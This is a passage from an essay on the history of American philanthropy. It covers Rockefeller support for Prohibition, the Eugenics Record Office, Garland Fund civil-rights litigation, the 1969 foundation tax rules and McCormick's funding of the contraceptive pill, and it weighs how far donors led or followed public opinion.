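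The Rockefellers gave nearly $194,000 between January 1917 and March 1919, while Congress and the states were adopting the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol. Rumours that they had "bought" Prohibition overstated their share. In 1921 Raymond Fosdick, an adviser to the younger Rockefeller, found that the family had supplied almost a quarter of the New York League's income the previous year. He suggested cutting this to a tenth to avoid bad publicity. The family favoured the New York branch most, so their share of the whole movement's income was probably much lower. Philanthropy Roundtable notes that the League's other rich donors included Henry Ford and Andrew Carnegie.

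Prohibition had more public support than its later reputation suggests. About half the states had gone dry before Congress acted, many by popular vote, and 46 of the 48 eventually ratified the amendment. But support was weaker than these figures suggest. The Newberry Library quotes a senator's remark that Americans "voted dry and drank wet". In 1919, Ohio's voters rejected their legislature's ratification by 479 votes out of a million, though the Supreme Court ruled that their vote had no effect.

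The Rockefellers gave the national, New York and Ohio Leagues almost as much in the four years after ratification as in the twenty before it, mainly to help enforce the law. Fosdick lost patience with the League well before his employer did, complaining that it wanted more law when it needed more public support. Rockefeller Jr. made his last gift to it in 1926. The retailer S. S. Kresge also stopped giving because he disliked the League's approach to enforcement, according to Westerville Public Library's *The Unraveling of National Prohibition*.

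In June 1932 Rockefeller Jr. called for the repeal of Prohibition in an open letter that newspapers across the country printed. He gave four main reasons: drinking had increased, illegal bars had replaced saloons and then multiplied, crime had grown, and respectable people's contempt for Prohibition had weakened respect for law in general. He still thought closing the saloons had been a blessing. His staff counted 4,509 editorials about the letter, which ran five to one in favour. Dighe suspects that concern for the family's place in history influenced the timing, since by then repeal looked likely.

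Rockefeller was probably wrong about the drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to 60 or 70%. Prohibition thus achieved part of its main aim. But its donors had won over nearly every state legislature without winning over the cities, and it failed because too many people refused to obey it.

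Rockefeller deserves some credit for changing his mind in public, which few large donors do. He also paid for a study of what should replace Prohibition, and nearly twenty states adopted its model law for state-run liquor sales. But he announced his change of mind six years after he had privately stopped funding the League, and he never gave money to the campaign for repeal.

### The Eugenics Record Office

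From 1904, the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research body endowed by Andrew Carnegie, funded the biologist Charles Davenport's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island. In 1910 Davenport persuaded Mary Harriman, the widow of the railway magnate E. H. Harriman, to fund a separate office next to the laboratory for the study of human heredity. Harry Laughlin, a former schoolteacher, ran the office from its opening until it closed.

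Harriman covered the running costs until the Carnegie Institution took over on 1 January 1918. A caption to The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* puts her gifts over eight years at more than $500,000. DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, the office's own records, give the same sum for the endowment she handed to the Carnegie Institution. But the office's final accounts, also held by DNALC, value the endowment at about a quarter of its gross cost, which was just over $1 million. Most likely, she gave half a million dollars in total, and the endowment was roughly half of that. On any of these figures the office was cheap, with a net cost over 29 years of $316,473, or about $900 a month.

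The people Harriman backed would have seemed reputable to an educated person of the time. *To the Rescue* (1915), an editorial in a medical journal, said that no humanitarian effort had ever equalled hers and listed the scientists who would supervise the work. Alexander Graham Bell was chairman, and the board included William Welch, a pathologist at Johns Hopkins, and the Yale economist Irving Fisher, who also campaigned for Prohibition.

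The office trained more than 200 field workers, most of them young women with college degrees, in summer courses at Cold Spring Harbor. They visited asylums, prisons and poor rural districts, interviewed relatives and neighbours, and recorded who in a family was "feeble-minded", alcoholic, criminal or "shiftless". Staff then drew up family trees and looked for the ratios that Gregor Mendel had found in peas. If a trait recurred across generations in roughly those ratios, they concluded that a gene caused it.

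Each step could produce a false result. A field worker with a few weeks' training might diagnose a dead relative from a neighbour's gossip. Her categories mixed medical conditions with poverty and bad reputation. She usually started from someone already in an institution, so she was bound to find problems in the families she studied. Relatives also share homes, schools and diets as well as genes, so a trait can run in a family without being inherited. The National Park Service now describes the office's methods as flawed.

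Sterilisation would have worked slowly even if the office had been right about the genes. Suppose feeble-mindedness affected one person in 100 and was caused by a single recessive gene, so that only people with two harmful copies had the condition. One gene copy in ten would then be harmful, since 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. Nine-tenths of the harmful copies would be in healthy carriers, whom no sterilisation law reached. If the state sterilised every affected person in every generation, the harmful version's share would fall from *q* to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. Cutting the condition from one person in 100 to one in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, and cutting it to one in 10,000 would take 90.

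The Cambridge geneticist R. C. Punnett, who was sympathetic to eugenics, published a calculation of this kind in 1917. The statistician R. A. Fisher replied in 1924 that the first generation alone would reduce cases by 17%, which is correct under the same formula. Sterilisation might therefore have had a modest early effect if the genetics had been right, but both calculations assumed a single gene that did not exist.

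### The model law and *Buck v. Bell*

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, three years before Harriman's first gift, and California followed in 1909, so her money did not start the practice. Adam Cohen's *Imbeciles* (2016) describes courts and statehouses as a serious obstacle to eugenicists before 1927. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill in 1905, and courts in New Jersey, New York, Michigan and Indiana struck down laws because they singled out people in institutions or gave them no fair hearing.

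Laughlin studied these defeats and drafted a model law designed to avoid similar ones. According to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*, constitutional scholars reviewed it. The model law, published in 1922, provided for hearings and appeals and covered a wide range of people, including the blind, the deaf, orphans, tramps and paupers. Virginia's 1924 act followed it closely but applied only to inmates of certain state institutions. According to the Supreme Court's later summary, which Paul Popenoe reprinted in *The Progress of Eugenical Sterilization*, the act's preamble presented sterilisation as a safe operation that would benefit everyone, since the state could release people it would otherwise have to keep.

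Virginia's officials wanted a test case and chose Carrie Buck, a teenager at the state colony for "epileptics and feeble-minded". Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already an inmate. At the trial Arthur Estabrook, a field worker from the Eugenics Record Office, testified about the family after briefly examining Buck's baby. Laughlin, who had never met Buck, testified in writing that her feeble-mindedness was hereditary. Buck's own lawyer, a former member of the colony's board, called no witnesses.

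The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Pierce Butler, the court's only Catholic, dissented without giving reasons. Buck's daughter, the third generation, made her school's honour roll before she died of an illness at the age of eight.

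American Heritage reports that 28 states had sterilisation laws by 1932 and that the yearly number of operations rose about tenfold after the ruling. It puts the total number of people sterilised at more than 60,000, while *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* puts it at almost 70,000. Men made up about 53% of those sterilised up to the end of 1927, but Cohen finds that women made up 67% of the institutional cases over the next five years. Superintendents admitted many of these women only to sterilise and release them.

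The office probably made a large difference in Virginia and a small one in California, which accounted for about 20,000 of the operations and had begun without its help. Across the country, the most important thing the money paid for was Laughlin's time. He turned a practice that judges kept rejecting into one the Supreme Court approved. He also advised the House committee that drafted the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

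### What the public thought

Few Americans had heard of eugenics when funders entered the field in 1910. When Oregon's legislature passed a sterilisation law in 1913, opponents forced a referendum, and voters rejected the law by about 53,000 to 42,000. The legislature passed another four years later.

By the time national polling began, opinion had moved towards the funders. *Fortune* magazine found in 1937 that about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives", 63% favoured sterilising criminals, and only 15% opposed both. *Euthenics, Eugenics and Compulsory Sterilization in Michigan* (Hodges, 1995) also describes broad support among that state's voters, doctors and lawyers. These figures may partly reflect the campaign itself, since by 1937 schoolbooks had taught eugenics for twenty years and the Supreme Court had endorsed it for ten. Even so, they make it hard to argue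 that rich donors imposed eugenics on an unwilling country.

Eugenics is therefore an awkward example for both sides of the argument about philanthropy. Critics cite it against unaccountable donors, but most citizens came to agree with those donors. It is also hard to reconcile with the defenders' claim that donors see further than the public, because a majority of Oregon's voters saw further than Harriman did.

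Most of the people who objected to eugenics were neither experts nor progressives. Catholics opposed sterilisation on principle and blocked bills in several states. The trial lawyer Clarence Darrow, who also called Prohibition a "reign of terror", attacked eugenics in 1926. A few geneticists, including Thomas Hunt Morgan, had doubts early on, but most of them kept quiet for years.

### Closure and apology

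In 1935 the Carnegie Institution asked an outside committee to review the office. The committee judged the records unsatisfactory for studying human genetics and recommended that the staff stop campaigning for sterilisation and immigration control. A year later, Time reported, a committee of the American Neurological Association criticised most existing sterilisation laws after a long study of how mental illness is inherited. By then Nazi Germany was sterilising people on a far larger scale under a law that resembled Laughlin's. Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary degree in 1936.

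Vannevar Bush, who became president of the Carnegie Institution in 1939, pressed Laughlin to retire and closed the office on 31 December. The office's final accounts still valued its archives at about a quarter of its total cost, although the review had found them of little scientific use four years earlier.

Apologies took much longer. Virginia's governor apologised in 2002 and California's in 2003, and in 2021 California enacted a programme to compensate survivors. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which now holds some of the records, quotes a 2014 complaint that many educational institutions still avoided discussing their part in eugenics. The Carnegie Institution has since apologised for its support, and the American Society of Human Genetics apologised in 2023 for the conduct of some of its early leaders. The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*.

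### Why public adoption was a poor filter

Reich's discovery argument relies on the public to reject bad experiments. Eugenics passed most of the checks a democracy has, but that did not show that its claims about heredity were true. Eminent scientists sat on the board, elected legislators passed the laws, the Supreme Court upheld them, and by 1937 most people approved.

Part of the trouble was that the endorsements depended on one another. Legislators trusted the scientists, and judges deferred to the legislators while relying on testimony from the office that had written the model law. An observer in 1927 could have counted three or four separate confirmations, even though much of the evidence came from one set of field notes in Cold Spring Harbor. The most effective checks came from people who did not rely on the office's science: judges who asked whether inmates had received a fair hearing,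 Catholics who thought the operation was wrong whatever its effects, and the voters of Oregon.

The Carnegie Institution also corrected its mistake sooner than the states did. It could withdraw its money with a single decision, whereas some states went on sterilising people under these laws into the 1970s. A donor can stop funding research that turns out to be bad, but this does not repeal laws already based on it.

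## Civil-rights litigation, 1922 to 1969

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court ruled that states could segregate people by race if the separate facilities were equal. Southern states used that ruling to build the Jim Crow system, in which Black people had separate and much worse schools and railway cars. In 1930 a small left-wing foundation pledged $100,000 to fight the system in court. It paid less than a third of that, but the campaign it helped start led to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which declared segregated public schools unconstitutional.

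### The Garland Fund

Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, turned 21 in 1920 and refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he thought private property was the main cause of unhappiness. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) describes how Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and give it away. In 1922 Baldwin incorporated the American Fund for Public Service, which most people called the Garland Fund. A rising stock market took its resources to nearly $2 million by the end of the decade, far less than the $575 million Rockefeller's foundations had already given away.

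The fund's dozen or so unpaid directors met every month in Greenwich Village. They included the Socialist politician Norman Thomas, the labour organiser Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, the lawyer Morris Ernst and a few communists. James Weldon Johnson, a poet and novelist who ran the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), was the only Black director the fund ever had.

The directors mainly wanted to strengthen the labour movement, and much of their spending achieved nothing. They gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper, the *New York Call*, which folded within months. They lost almost $40,000 in bail money when labour organisers fled to the Soviet Union. Baldwin later described most of the grants as "blood transfusions" to dying organisations.

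Black organisations received about 5% of the money. The first grants to the NAACP, $2,500 in 1922 and $865.50 in early 1923, paid for newspaper advertisements supporting a federal anti-lynching bill. The fund then gave another $4,500 towards running costs and a new office. According to Witt (2020), its support that year was 10% of the NAACP's budget.

### A plan for lawsuits

In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that they or their committees had sponsored. That October a committee of Johnson, Ernst and the magazine editor Lewis Gannett proposed giving the NAACP around $300,000 to sue for equal rights in schools, voting, railway travel and jury service. By the following spring the committee had cut the request to $100,000, dropped the voting suits and added suits against residential segregation.

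The committee presented the plan to their colleagues as a way to help labour. Employers could use Black workers to break strikes, and most white unions would not admit them, so the committee argued that more money for unions would be wasted until somebody dealt with race. Baldwin disagreed because he thought class was the real basis of oppression. The communists wanted to fund groups that sought self-determination for Black Southerners. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, calls the dispute a "knock-down, drag-out battle". The grant passed by six votes to five.

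The stock market crash then wiped out much of the fund's wealth, and the NAACP received barely $30,000. Witt puts this at 3% of the fund's lifetime spending, though his other figures imply about half that. The *Call* alone had received nearly twice as much as the NAACP. Few people remember the Garland Fund's other grants, and its reputation for foresight rests on this small one, which almost failed to pass.

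### From Margold to *Brown*

The NAACP used some of the money to hire Nathan Margold, a Harvard-trained lawyer, to plan the campaign. In his 1931 report, Margold explained why the obvious approach, accepting *Plessy* and suing for the equality it promised, would not work. Lawyers would have to prove in each of the South's hundreds of school districts that Black children received less. Officials who lost could comply for a year and then underfund Black schools again, and the lawyers would have to file a new suit.

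Margold therefore proposed attacking segregation itself wherever states combined it with unequal spending. If the same schools served everyone, officials would find it harder to direct money to white pupils. He saw integration mainly as a way to enforce fair funding, which is why Witt (2025) calls his report an argument about power rather than rights in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*.

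Charles Hamilton Houston, who had turned Howard University's law school into a training ground for civil-rights lawyers, took charge in 1934 as the NAACP's full-time counsel. He told the fund that he could not fight segregation in both schools and transport across the country with only $10,000, and he chose schools. He also postponed Margold's direct attack because he expected judges to reject it until they had smaller precedents to rely on.

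Houston began with graduate and professional schools. Most Southern states had none for Black students, so they could not claim to offer equal ones, and building a second law school for a handful of people would be expensive. He also sued over teachers' pay, where districts often published separate scales for Black and white staff and inequality was easy to prove. Thurgood Marshall, his former student, succeeded him in 1938 and set up the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) two years later. Their main victories built on one another:

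- In 1936 Maryland's highest court ordered the state's law school to admit Donald Murray, a Black applicant.
- In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri could not meet its duty by paying a Black student to attend law school in another state.
- In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that Norfolk, Virginia, could not pay Black teachers less because of their race.
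- In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Supreme Court found that a new law school for Black Texans was not equal to the University of Texas, partly because it lacked the university's reputation and influential alumni.

*Sweatt* made segregation very hard to defend, because a new school could not match the reputation of an established one. Marshall then stopped suing for equal facilities and challenged segregation directly. LDF's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All* notes that the lawyers now relied on social science, including psychologists' evidence that segregation harmed Black children. The Supreme Court combined cases from Kansas, South Carolina, Virginia and Delaware as *Brown*, and ruled unanimously for the families on 17 May 1954. Margold had objected to segregation because it let states spend less on Black children, but his direct attack succeeded because the Court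 held that separation was itself unequal.

The Garland Fund paid for Margold's research and helped Houston to start work, at a time when the NAACP had almost no other large donors. But the fund closed in 1941, and the NAACP's members, local branches and poorly paid lawyers sustained most of the campaign. Membership grew from about 50,000 in 1940 to about 450,000 in 1946. Without the grant, a similar campaign would probably have started later, and might well have begun with a different issue. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis therefore goes too far when she writes that *Brown* would never have happened without the fund.

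### Did the fund capture the NAACP?

Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the NAACP gave up something important to get the Garland Fund's money. She uses the term "movement capture" for private funders using their money to redirect an organisation's agenda, either by attaching grants to new goals or by changing the priority of existing ones. She expects this when an organisation is young or short of money and has few other funders. Before the Garland Fund, the NAACP had no foundation support and no donor who gave $1,000 or more.

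The NAACP's priority had been to stop lynching and mob violence. White militiamen had nearly killed Johnson himself in a Jacksonville park in 1901. From 1916 the organisation investigated lynchings and publicised its findings. It persuaded Presidents Wilson and Harding to condemn lynching, and in 1922 the House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill, though Southern Democrats blocked it in the Senate. In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), the NAACP won a Supreme Court ruling that a trial controlled by a mob was not fair. Francis argues that the NAACP's leaders reasonably expected their breakthrough to come on this issue.

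She then counted how often the NAACP's board minutes mentioned different issues between 1911 and 1940. Racial violence came first every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. Her explanation relies on several documents:

- In 1924 Johnson gave the fund five recommendations. Publicity against lynching came first, a legal defence fund second, and a fair share of school funding last.
- The October 1929 plan allotted $10,000 to lynching, the smallest item in its budget. The 1930 plan had no programme against it.
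- In March 1930 Ernst complained that Walter White, who was then running the NAACP in Johnson's absence, was slow to send cost estimates. Johnson advised White privately that Ernst probably wanted the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours".
- White asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted. When he sent a draft two weeks later, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship".

Francis reads White's delay as quiet resistance and concludes that the focus on schools came mainly from Ernst. She also notes that the fund held three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the grant, and that its board had abandoned Garland's original instruction not to control grantees' policies.

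Mark Tushnet's *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education* (1987) credits the NAACP with more of the initiative. It traces the interest in schools to studies of Southern school spending by W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, and to a memo in which White set out a plan. Tushnet also doubts that anyone followed a master plan. In his account, Houston and Marshall kept adapting the campaign to their budget, the plaintiffs they could find and the wishes of the NAACP's members.

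Witt's book *The Radical Fund* (2025) likewise presents education as Black leaders' idea. Du Bois applied for money to study Southern schools in November 1924, more than four years before the fund started designing its own projects. Witt finds that by 1926 the NAACP had chosen to save part of its anti-lynching grant. Lynchings had fallen from 61 in 1922 to 28 in 1923 by the NAACP's count, and Witt thinks this left Johnson looking for a new priority. Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the fund. He now prefers "mutual remaking", because Black organisations learned about organising from the unions, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism held them back.

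Francis and Witt used the same archives and disagree largely about how to read what people tell a funder. Witt relies on letters in which Johnson, Du Bois and White described better schools as a step towards organising Black workers. The three men knew the board cared most about labour, so they may have been telling it what it wanted to hear. The private letters between Johnson and White are better evidence of what they thought, but the passages Francis quotes mention neither schools nor lynching. White's examples of lawsuits that were ready to begin included voting cases. The letters show that Ernst had a great deal of control over the proposal, but not that he replaced lynching with education against the NAACP's wishes.

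The fall in lynching may explain why the NAACP wanted a new campaign in 1926, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Racial violence still dominated the NAACP's board meetings until 1931, and the Tuskegee Institute's count of lynchings rose from 10 in 1929 to 21 in 1930, the year of the grant.

Francis is probably right that the NAACP would not have made schools its main campaign in the early 1930s without the fund. But the grant originally covered four issues, and the Depression and Houston's decision reduced them to one. The NAACP also kept lobbying for anti-lynching laws, as Francis acknowledges, and the House passed two more bills by 1940. "Capture" seems to me too strong a word, though it describes the imbalance of power better than "collaboration" does. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022, and nobody can say whether a better-funded campaign would have got a bill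 through the Senate sooner.

### Opinion before and after *Brown*

No pollster had asked about school segregation when the fund made its pledge. In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center asked white Americans whether Black and white children should attend the same schools. About 30% said yes, but only 2% did in the South. The fund was therefore well ahead of white opinion in 1930, especially in the South.

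By 1954 national opinion had largely caught up with the lawyers. Gallup found that just over half of Americans approved of *Brown* and about 40% disapproved, but about 70% of Southerners disapproved. The lawyers had asked the Court to overrule a regional majority, but a national majority agreed with them. The Southern majority also had a weak claim to deference, because Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting on the laws that segregated them. In 1994, 87% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the decision.

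### How much did *Brown* change?

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues that *Brown* achieved very little by itself. His main evidence is the share of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy who attended school with any white children:

| School year | Share |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1968–69 | 32% |
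| 1972–73 | 91% |

Ten years after Brown v. Board of Education, almost 99% of Black children in the South still attended all-Black schools. In 1955 the Court had told districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", and most Southern officials treated this as permission to wait. Rosenberg attributes the later desegregation to Congress. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and a 1965 education law greatly increased the amount they stood to lose. He concludes that courts can produce major social change only when other institutions support them.

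Rosenberg also looked for indirect effects. If *Brown* had drawn the country's attention to civil rights, he reasoned, press coverage of the issue should have risen soon afterwards, and activists should have cited the decision as their inspiration. He found little sign of either.

The legal historian Michael Klarman agrees that *Brown* desegregated few schools but thinks it mattered because of the backlash. In his account, the ruling led Southern voters to replace moderate politicians with defiant segregationists. Television then showed the segregationists' police attacking peaceful demonstrators, and the outrage in the North helped pass the civil-rights laws of 1964 and 1965. If he is right, the funders succeeded partly by provoking their opponents, much as the abolitionists had.

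Other critics dispute Rosenberg's account of what courts did. At the first mass meeting of the Montgomery bus boycott, in 1955, Martin Luther King Jr. told the crowd that if they were wrong, the Supreme Court was wrong. The boycott ended in victory in 1956, when federal judges applied *Brown* to buses. Michael McCann, another political scientist, argues that court victories also change what people think they can demand, an effect that enrolment figures do not measure. Rosenberg's own figures show the largest increase after 1968, when the Court told districts to adopt plans that would work immediately. In 1969 it refused to allow any more delay.

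Rosenberg's evidence decisively refutes the idea that *Brown* desegregated Southern schools through its own authority, but it is less convincing as evidence that the litigation was unnecessary. Federal officials could threaten to cut off funding to segregated districts because the Court had already made segregation unlawful, and when they pressed districts to comply, LDF's lawyers could sue those that refused.

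Desegregation also caused harm that the donors had not foreseen. Witt cites estimates that it displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers and 2,250 Black principals over 25 years, because officials tended to close Black schools and keep white staff. Du Bois had warned in 1935 that Black children needed an education more than they needed either segregated or mixed schools.

### The Voter Education Project

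More Americans supported desegregation than supported the protests for it. In May 1961, Black and white activists known as Freedom Riders took buses through the South to test rulings against segregated transport, and mobs beat them in Alabama. Gallup found soon afterwards that about two-thirds of Americans approved of desegregating buses and waiting rooms, but only 22% approved of what the riders were doing and 61% disapproved. In June 1963, 49% of Americans, but only 12% of white Southerners, supported a law opening hotels, restaurants and theatres to everyone. Before the March on Washington that August, 23% of those who had heard of the planned march viewed it favourably and 60% unfavourably.

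Attorney General Robert Kennedy wanted the Freedom Rides to stop, and in June 1961 he urged student activists to register Black voters instead. His officials encouraged foundations to pay for the work. Stephen Currier hosted meetings that summer to plan a campaign. He and his wife Audrey, a granddaughter of the banker Andrew Mellon, had set up the Taconic Foundation in 1958. The Voter Education Project opened in Atlanta in 1962. Taconic, the Field Foundation and the Stern Family Fund provided most of the roughly $870,000 the project spent by 1964. The project gave money to the NAACP, the National Urban League, King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

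Some activists thought the government and its wealthy friends were offering them money to stop protesting. SNCC nearly split over the offer in August 1961, until Ella Baker, an older organiser who advised the students, persuaded them to pursue both protest and voter registration. The activists were right that Kennedy wanted the protests to stop. Their criticism resembles the one Francis makes of the Garland Fund. In both cases, a movement short of money had to choose between its own tactics and those that donors would support.

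But registration did not make SNCC more moderate. White officials in Mississippi treated it as an attack, and in September 1961 a state legislator shot and killed Herbert Lee, a farmer who had helped the campaign. SNCC's work there led to a challenge to the state's all-white delegation at the 1964 Democratic convention, which embarrassed the national party. Mass protest also continued, most famously in Birmingham in 1963. The activists had a stronger complaint about safety, because they believed federal officials had promised to protect them, and they received very little protection.

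The project counted almost 700,000 new Black voters across the South by 1964, though some of them would have registered anyway, especially with a presidential election approaching. In Mississippi it registered fewer than 4,000, and in late 1963 it stopped most of its funding there to concentrate on places where the same money would register more people. About 7% of eligible Black Mississippians could vote in 1964. Donors could pay for organisers, but only the government could make hostile registrars enrol people. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed federal officials to register people directly, and by 1967 about 60% of eligible Black Mississippians could vote.

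Currier also raised about $800,000 for the main civil-rights organisations in the summer of 1963. Malcolm X, then the Nation of Islam's best-known spokesman, said white donors had used this money to take over the March on Washington and make it harmless. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that foundation grants had mostly followed Black protest rather than started it, and had gone mainly to moderate, professional organisations. By the 1960s most of these donors were supporting a movement already under way, which makes them weaker examples of foresight than the Garland Fund.

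### The Ford Foundation and the 1969 Act

The Ford Foundation, the country's largest, moved into civil rights after McGeorge Bundy became its president in 1966. In 1967 it gave $175,000 to the Cleveland branch of CORE, which spent part of the money registering Black voters. That November Cleveland elected Carl Stokes, the first Black mayor of a major American city. The foundation said the registration drive was non-partisan, but the drive had clearly helped Stokes more than his opponent. Ford also supported an experiment in community control of schools in Brooklyn, which led to a bitter teachers' strike in 1968. After Robert Kennedy was assassinated that year, the foundation gave eight of his former aides travel and study grants worth $131,000.

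Many members of Congress concluded that a tax-exempt fortune was being used to interfere in politics. Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, had been investigating foundations since 1961, mainly because he thought rich families used them to avoid tax and control companies. John Rooney, a congressman from Brooklyn, complained in 1969 that a wealthy opponent had used a foundation to win votes against him. Many committee members found Bundy's testimony that February arrogant, which made matters worse. The Treasury had also just reported that more than 150 people with high incomes had paid no income tax. Ford's grants were only one cause of the Tax Reform Act of 1969, but they largely explain its rules on political activity.

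The Act taxed foundations' investment income at 4%, introduced the minimum annual payout and banned most financial dealings with their own donors. It also brought in the limits on lobbying and electioneering that still bind foundations, and added two narrower rules, all backed by heavy penalties:

- Foundations could fund voter registration only through non-partisan groups that worked in at least five states and over more than one election. No such group could take more than a quarter of its support from a single foundation.
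- They needed advance approval from the tax authorities for their procedures before giving travel or study grants to individuals.

The registration rule would have prevented Ford's grant in Cleveland, and the rule on individual grants was a response to the money for Kennedy's aides. The Senate Finance Committee had wanted to go further and end every foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate removed that provision. The Voter Education Project survived by becoming an independent organisation and finding more donors.

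The restrictions also applied to foundations that had never funded anything controversial. A donor who provokes a backlash can harm the whole field, as the Tappans' postal campaign had harmed people who took no part in it. On the other hand, a legislature that subsidises private giving is entitled to set its terms, and this one still let foundations fund research, public education and lawsuits.

The law professor David Pozen suggests that tax law since 1969 has pushed foundations towards litigation and away from other ways of seeking change. Witt doubts this. He argues that if a movement needs lawsuits and organising together, making lawsuits cheaper leaves it with more money for both. But this assumes that the movement decides how to divide the money. Ernst's committee chose lawsuits in 1930 and Currier's foundation chose voter registration in 1961, and in both cases the organisations doing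 the work had to adjust.

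## The contraceptive pill and population control, 1951 to 1977

In 1951 Margaret Sanger, who had opened America's first birth-control clinic 35 years earlier, found a biologist willing to work on a contraceptive pill. The next year John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the founder of Standard Oil, set up the Population Council to slow population growth in poor countries. The same small group of donors supported both projects. Rockefeller's father had given anonymously to Sanger's organisation, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Women's Rights in the Population Field*. The Ford Foundation, which paid for much of the Council's work, helped fund a training programme at the laboratory that developed the pill.

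The pill is now a standard example of successful philanthropy. Few people defend what population control became in India, where the government sterilised about 11 million people between 1975 and 1977, many of them under threat.

### Why McCormick had to pay

Sanger's biologist was Gregory Pincus, who had lost his post at Harvard in the 1930s and ran a small laboratory in Worcester, Massachusetts. Jonathan Eig, who wrote a history of the pill, says in GBH's *How the Pill Was Born in Massachusetts* (2016) that Sanger had been looking for such a person since the 1910s. Her organisation gave Pincus a small grant to test progesterone, a hormone that stops the ovaries from releasing more eggs during pregnancy. The hormone stopped rabbits from ovulating, but trials in women would cost far more than the grant.

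Few potential funders wanted to be involved. About thirty states still had laws against selling contraceptives. As late as 1959, President Eisenhower said he could not imagine a less proper subject for government than birth control. Drug companies feared a Catholic boycott and doubted that healthy women would take a drug every day for years. G. D. Searle, which had paid for Pincus's earlier hormone research, turned him down in 1951.

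Katharine McCormick had a biology degree from MIT and had been an officer of the national suffrage association. She met Sanger in 1917 and, according to PBS, smuggled diaphragms into the country for Sanger's clinics in the 1920s. But she was fighting her husband's family for control of his fortune, so she gave to causes they approved of, such as research on schizophrenia. He died in 1947, and it took her another five years to settle the estate and pay the taxes.

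Katharine McCormick met Gregory Pincus in 1953 and wrote him a cheque that day, for $40,000 according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control* or $20,000 according to HistoryNet. She then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, and more than $2 million in total. At that rate she would have given between $1 million and $1.3 million by 1960, so much of the $2 million probably came after the pill was on sale.

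McCormick probably paid for most of the research done outside Searle. Philanthropy Roundtable calls her the "sole and entire funder", which slightly overstates her role, because Sanger's organisation paid for the rabbits, and Searle supplied the hormones and prepared the application to regulators. McCormick also shaped the research. Sanger and others suggested funding basic research at several laboratories, but McCormick wanted a product that women could buy soon, and she moved to Massachusetts to hurry the researchers along.

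Chemists at Searle and at Syntex, a company in Mexico, had already made synthetic versions of progesterone that worked when swallowed, so somebody would eventually have tried them as contraceptives. But the companies were reluctant, and without McCormick the pill might plausibly have come five or ten years later, though nobody can know.

### The trials

Pincus recruited John Rock, a Catholic gynaecologist near Boston who was already giving hormones to infertile women. Massachusetts law made it risky to study contraception openly, so from 1954 they presented their tests on about fifty of Rock's patients as fertility research. Pincus also gave the hormones to psychiatric patients at Worcester State Hospital, who could not consent. Philanthropy Roundtable says researchers had tested the drugs on only about 60 women, for a year or less, when Pincus announced he had a working pill.

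The larger trials began in 1956 in Río Piedras, Puerto Rico, where contraception was legal and local officials worried about overcrowding. More than 200 women in a housing project took the pill in the first year. They knew it prevented pregnancy, but the researchers did not tell them it was experimental or might harm them. About 17% complained of nausea, dizziness, headaches or vomiting. Edris Rice-Wray, the doctor who ran the trial, concluded that the pill worked but had too many side effects for general use. Pincus thought most of the complaints were psychological. Three women died during the trials, and nobody carried out autopsies.

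The early pill's dose was very high. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* gives it as 9.85 milligrams of a synthetic progesterone and 150 micrograms of oestrogen, compared with 0.1 to 3 milligrams and 20 to 50 micrograms in modern pills. The ratios are a rough guide because the compounds differ in strength. Women taking the early pill had a higher risk of blood clots. One of the doctors, Celso-Ramón García, kept returning to Puerto Rico to examine the women. His obituary, *In memoriam*, calls this "a personal mission" because the study's protocol did not require it. His examinations helped persuade manufacturers to lower the dose.

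The Food and Drug Administration approved the pill for menstrual disorders in 1957 and for contraception in June 1960. Searle's application covered 897 women, of whom only 132 had taken the pill for a year or more.

American law did not require researchers to get consent for drug trials until 1962, and many doctors of the time behaved no better. This helps explain the conduct but doesn't fully excuse it. Poor women in Puerto Rico took the risks of a drug whose main market was on the mainland, and McCormick's pressure for speed probably added to those risks.

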